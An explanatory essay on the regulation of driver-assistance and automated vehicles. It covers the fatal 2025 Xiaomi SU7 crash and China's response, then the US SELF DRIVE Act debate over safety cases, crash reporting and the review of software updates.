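On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour in Anhui province with highway driver assistance on when it reached roadworks. Barriers closed its lane and sent traffic onto the opposite carriageway. According to the log data Xiaomi released, the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later and braked, but the car hit a concrete barrier within another few seconds, killing three university students. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 kilometres an hour.

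The alert came two to four seconds before the impact. By the formula used earlier for Level 2 warnings, a driver at that speed who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 4.8 seconds of warning. Xiaomi also said that the car's separate emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. Roadworks are common, so it is hard to call the scene unfamiliar without seeing the training data. The system failed more clearly by letting the car approach the roadworks at full speed and then relying on a person to react in time.

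Chinese regulators responded quickly. In April 2025 the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do, not to test unfinished features on customers, and to be more careful with over-the-air updates. In September, almost six months after the crash, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to correct the highway assistance, which regulators said might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle certain "extreme" situations.

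The same month, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, intended to apply from 2027. Systems would have to pass track and road tests, monitor the driver, restrict their use to suitable conditions and record data. Unlike most American rules, the standard covers the Level 2 systems that ordinary owners use. Driver monitoring may help most with unforeseen hazards, since an attentive driver can respond to an obstacle whether or not the tests include it.

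For higher levels of automation, China has started with narrow approvals. In December 2025 it allowed two Level 3 models to operate on specified roads, one of them only in congestion at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Under firm braking, a car stops in about 14 metres from that speed, compared with 74 metres from 116 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 China's representative told the UN drafting group that the country's own regulation for automated driving would build on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Detailed tests will be easier to enforce than a general argument about safety, but they also give developers more tests to train their systems to pass.

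### Whether to demand proof first

Supporters of a lighter approach argue that requiring prior approval also harms people, because delays keep human drivers on the road. Representative Gus Bilirakis made a similar argument for the SELF DRIVE Act, saying automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026)). An industry group that represents Waymo backs the bill, which would replace differing state laws with one federal framework.

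The evidence of lower injury rates comes almost entirely from Waymo, so it supports letting Waymo expand more than it supports letting an untested competitor start. Waymo also built much of that record in California, under a permit system.

Critics reply that recalls leave the public to discover the hazards. Michael Brooks, director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that federal defect enforcement is often "incredibly slow and ineffective". In his written testimony, Brooks (2026) compared the safety case in the draft SELF DRIVE Act to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He objected that companies would keep the document and show it to the government only on demand or after a crash. At the same hearing, Representative Lori Trahan asked for more data on unexpected stops and their effect on first responders,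 Smart Cities Dive reported.

Brooks was discussing a January draft. The bill introduced in February directs NHTSA to write safety regulations, which answers part of his criticism, but his point about submission still seems right. A safety case can expose a false assumption before the first incident only if someone outside the company has read it by then. Brooks also wants Congress to require crash reporting by law, because NHTSA can change its order at any time, and to extend the requirement to incidents without a crash. The extension would add incidents involving closed lanes and school buses to the federal record.

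The industry's strongest practical objection is that reviewing updates before release would delay fixes. At the rate Waymo's cars were receiving school-bus citations in autumn 2025, a 60-day review of the correction could have meant roughly 15 more. But an update in August had introduced the fault, and reviewing that release might have prevented all the citations. Regulators could let a company release an urgent correction at once and review it afterwards, while requiring evidence in advance for updates that change how the car drives more generally. The company would have to run its full set of tests in both cases, because an urgent correction could also introduce a fault.
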